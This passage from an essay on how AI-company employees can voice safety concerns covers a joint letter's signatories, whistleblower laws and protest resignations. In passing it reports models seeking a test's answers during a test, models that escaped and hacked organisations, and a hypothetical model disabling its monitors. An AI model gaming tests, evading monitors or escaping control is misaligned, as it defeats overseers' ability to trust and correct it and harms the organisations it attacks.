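The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after it appeared, and Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it. An early count, using employee numbers from LinkedIn, estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These percentages are rough, and they understate support among researchers if many of the employees who didn't sign work in sales or administration.

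*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an unofficial copy of the signatory list made on the first day, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 people signed anonymously. Many of the anonymous signatories worked at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed under his own name. They may have feared strangers online more than their managers, but their anonymity suggests that an employer's approval doesn't remove every risk of speaking publicly.

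#### The price of agreement

A joint letter has to be acceptable to its most reluctant signatory. Soares went through this one clause by clause and called it decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would start by describing how it might improve commutes. He also thought "emerging risks" was ambiguous, because a signatory could mean the end of humanity while a reader could take it to mean today's hacking incidents.

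Soares wanted the signatories to say that society might need the option to *stop* before automated research got out of control. thezvi agreed with him about the danger but thought that many people would not have signed a letter containing the word "stop". Both are probably right. A joint letter is good evidence that a large group believes at least what it contains, but readers can't reliably judge from it how worried any one signatory is.

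The signatories could partly solve this by adding their own comments. On the first day 70 of them did, and their views varied widely. Gao wrote that the world was locked in a deadly race and had to slow down together to survive. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making a catastrophe more likely. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. A politician can usefully learn from the letter that all the signatories want the option to slow down, but she has to read the comments to learn why.

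#### What the letter tells us about the debate

Nanda and Gao both signed the July letter, as did Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon. In the debate, Nanda had said he would be shocked if more than 50 company employees publicly asked for everyone, including themselves, to be shut down, and Soares had agreed that 50 might be hard to reach. The letter had over 20 times as many names, but this doesn't prove them wrong because its signers asked for much less. Nanda called keeping the option of a slowdown "obviously good", so he could sign without changing his mind about a ban.

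The letter fits Soares's prediction somewhat better. He had guessed that as few as 12 respected people at one company could gradually make it acceptable to speak candidly there, eventually even for its chief executive. Within a year Amodei had signed the letter and said on television that "we need to slow down". Hubinger also gave his estimate of the risk of extinction while working at Anthropic, as Soares had expected someone there could.

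But Nanda had predicted that changing a company's culture would get easier as AI became scarier, and AI did become much scarier. Shortly before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that the models behind the Hugging Face attack had been looking for the answers to a test they were taking. We can't tell how much of the new candour came from brave colleagues rather than events like this.

Signing the letter also took little courage for a junior researcher whose chief executive had signed it, because she was agreeing with her boss.

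#### What staff speech can take credit for

Some effects of the letter are easy to trace. A week later, New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer supported it by name in his office's *STATEMENT* (2026). He also cited the models that had escaped and hacked real organisations, so the letter wasn't his only reason.

It is less clear whether the letter affected what the companies did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the day after the letter that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, but he may have been discussing it for months. In September Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to a growing concern. She gave the July letter as an example of that concern. Axios attributed OpenAI's partial pause to the Hugging Face attack. The attack could easily have caused both the letter and the pause, in which case the pause might have happened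 without the letter.

The pause was also limited, since OpenAI told reporters that by 28 August it had begun training a model much more powerful than any it had released.

On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He presented the essay as a sequel to the one he had written in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and security, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

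Amodei used the letter's title as a heading in his essay, but that doesn't show that his staff persuaded him. He had signed the letter too, so he may have been following them, leading them or reacting to the same evidence. The company with the highest proportion of signatories took the costly step of delaying, which hints that its staff had some influence. But a company that hires a lot of worried people probably also has worried leaders, and either group could explain the delay. A record of the decision, or an executive's account of what changed his mind, would be better evidence.

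Endorsing a letter requires very little of a company. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Signatories who want to know whether their employer meant its endorsement could ask which bills its lobbyists oppose.

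#### Adding a threat to leave

The most successful letter by AI company staff was about who should lead the company, not about safety. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. In Hirschman's terms, they combined voice with a credible threat of exit, directed at people who could grant their demand immediately.

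The July signatories didn't threaten to leave, and what they wanted depended partly on foreign governments. One reader of thezvi's post made this comparison and concluded that the letter wouldn't work. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, called such letters very useful because they give politicians cover to act. The two judgements are compatible, because a letter that can't force anyone to act may still protect someone who already wants to.

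### Reporting to a regulator

A regulator can look at confidential evidence without publishing it, and may be able to demand more. Reporting to a regulator is therefore often the best choice for a safety researcher who has found something alarming but dangerous to make public. It is much less useful for a researcher who has only a general belief that AI will probably kill everyone, because the regulator has nothing to investigate and the law may not protect her.

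The "Right to Warn" letter criticized a gap in whistleblower laws. These laws usually protect people who report illegal acts, but the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal. Legislators have since filled part of that gap.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the Act, or activities they reasonably believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include a model that evades its developer's control.

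The Act probably protects a safety researcher who discovers that a model has been disabling its monitors and tells the state's attorney general. It probably doesn't protect her if she tells him only that she puts the chance of extinction at 10%, since that isn't a specific danger, and it doesn't protect her if she tells a newspaper instead. It may not cover a capabilities researcher whatever she reports, because managing these risks may not be part of her job.

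The United States had no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen the bills before it. One bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover reports of breaches of federal law and of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Existing securities laws protect people who report fraud against investors. These laws became more relevant to Anthropic's staff when its shares began trading in November. A researcher there may have a case if she reports that the company has misled shareholders about safety, but reporting a danger alone would not be enough.

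The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. Staff must normally report to their employer or the authorities before going public. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. This exception might cover a risk of extinction, but only if the information concerns a breach, such as a company's failure to assess and reduce the serious risks of its most capable models.

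| Law | What it protects | Who can receive the report | Does a general belief that AI may kill everyone count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Reports of a breach, or of a specific and substantial danger | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Probably not |
| US securities law | Reports of fraud or other securities violations | Regulators and, at listed companies, managers | No |
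| EU directive and AI Act | Reports of actual or likely breaches | Employer and authorities, and sometimes the public | No |

Many of Google DeepMind's staff work in London, where the law is a little broader. British workers can report that someone's health or safety is "likely" to be endangered, even if nobody has broken a law. But a tribunal took "likely" in a neighbouring clause to mean more probable than not. A researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% might therefore fail the test, however many lives are at stake.

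Legal protection is therefore weakest for the kind of warning that Hubinger and Coxon gave, which expressed a general fear to the public. But an older California law stops employers from controlling their staff's political activities, which the state's highest court has read to include supporting a cause. The law may protect an employee who campaigns for a pause in her own time, though it wouldn't let her publish company secrets.

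Even a protected report can fail. Retaliation is hard to prove, as the dismissal in January showed. The regulator may lack the expertise to understand the evidence or the power to act on it, and confidentiality can prevent the researcher from finding out which. The Trump administration had largely resisted binding AI rules, so a federal office might agree with her and still do nothing. Before she sends anything, she should take legal advice and decide how long to wait before trying something else.

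### Resigning and giving reasons

Resigning frees a researcher from her employer's media policy and from any suspicion that she is protecting her job. It is also evidence that she believes what she says, especially if she gives up equity, as Coxon did at Anthropic.

Kokotajlo's resignation led OpenAI to change its exit terms after the press reported them, an unusually clear case of one departure changing a company's policy. He succeeded in part because he had a specific grievance that journalists could document and OpenAI could fix in a few days. A researcher who resigns because she thinks the whole industry is reckless has no such grievance, and her former employer can carry on as before.

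Some people plan for a protest resignation from the start. In *Debate*, an online exchange about whether it is ethical to work at companies building more capable AI, one participant says he sometimes jokes that friends at corrupt institutions should rise through the ranks and quit dramatically when something terrible happens. But he thinks most well-meaning people overestimate their ability to resist corruption while they wait. Hirschman's trap makes this plan even less reliable, since someone who has spent ten years gaining influence will find that influence hardest to give up.

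Resignations can also make a company less cautious. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 safety researchers think catastrophe is fairly likely. If 20 of them resign and only two of their replacements share that view, the proportion of worried researchers falls from 30% to 12%. An internal memo warning about the risk would then have fewer sympathetic readers, and people who saw an anonymous survey of the team might conclude that its experts had become less worried, although the danger hadn't changed.

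Soares thought the effect would be quite different if every alignment researcher resigned at once and explained why. He argued that companies use safety research to justify continuing, so policymakers would be shocked to see it stop. Nanda doubted this because much of the ordinary work of training a model involves getting it to do what people want, and a company could call the remaining staff's work alignment. But he agreed that a mass resignation with public statements would have some impact.

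Hardly anyone will resign first in the hope that hundreds will follow. The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium wrote that he would probably quit if large numbers of people at rival companies felt as he did, but he didn't believe they did. Researchers in his position could pledge to leave if, say, 500 others across several companies made the same pledge. Nobody would have to quit unless enough people signed. If far fewer did, the researchers would learn that a mass resignation wasn't feasible and could plan accordingly.

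A researcher who leaves on her own should read her exit agreement before signing it and refuse any clause that would stop her from criticising the company. She should also speak fairly soon. At the pace of AI development in 2026, what she knows about her employer's models will be out of date within months, leaving her with little advantage over other outsiders.
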